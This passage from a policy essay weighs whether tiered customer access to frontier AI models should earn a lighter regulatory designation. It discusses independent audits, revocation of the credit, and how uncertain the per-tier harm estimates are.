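Protecting the weights, testing the model without its safeguards, supervising staff use, keeping records and reporting incidents should be required whatever the access tiers look like, because these duties concern risks that the tiers share. Samwald and colleagues accept that companies don't have to duplicate assessments that still fit the risks, so a single test of the underlying model could serve every tier until the model changed.

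Finally, someone independent would have to audit the declarations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the current American process because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It adds that no established criteria exist for choosing trusted partners. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

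These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, so they are better placed to audit than a firm the developer hires. But they work under Defense Department contracts, so they would be less independent when auditing a military tier. For the other tiers, auditors could compare the accounts in the server logs with the declared tiers, submit false applications and try to get past the filters.

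If the audit found that a company had broken its conditions, the regulator could end the credit. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that in June the Commerce Department kept a similar power over Anthropic's models, which it could use if circumstances changed. That condition is too vague for a permanent law, because companies would need to know in advance which changes could end their credit.

### Whether this is too complex

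The case against using tiers at all is that nobody could apply such a rule reliably. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission says conditions should be simple to check because so many companies have to work out whether the law covers them. A rule with three tiers would need 12 numbers, several of them guesses, instead of the single number for training compute. If the estimates of the specialised tier's share of misusers and harm per success could each be three times too high or too low, the tier's expected harm could be anywhere from about 11 to 900 units.

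Rough figures may still be good enough, because the regulator only needs to know which side of the limit the total falls on. With 55 units from the other two tiers, the total would be between 66 and 955, which is above the limit of 60 either way. If the limit were 100, though, the result would depend on the guesses.

The extra work could also be optional. A company that didn't think the credit was worth the trouble could accept the duties that come with the underlying model and file nothing about its tiers. That would spare most companies the work, but the regulator would still need people who could evaluate applications, which the largest companies would be best able to prepare.

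Supporters of using tiers reply that a rule based only on capability is too blunt. It puts a model used by 100 vetted engineers in the same category as one open to 10 million strangers, and it gives a company no credit for spending heavily on vetting. This complaint has some force, but companies have other reasons to vet customers. Axios points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous hacking abilities among trusted users while making money from them. A lighter designation would partly reward companies for something they already do for profit.

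A capability-based category is also less blunt if the duties on customer misuse can shrink with exposure, as the EU's principle of proportionality allows.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can measure how often misusers get through vetting. If auditors submitted fake applications to several companies for a few years and got consistent results, there would be a better case for letting access tiers affect a model's designation. Without those results, the regulator would be guessing, and a mistake in its figures for the specialised tier could outweigh everything it knew about the public tier.
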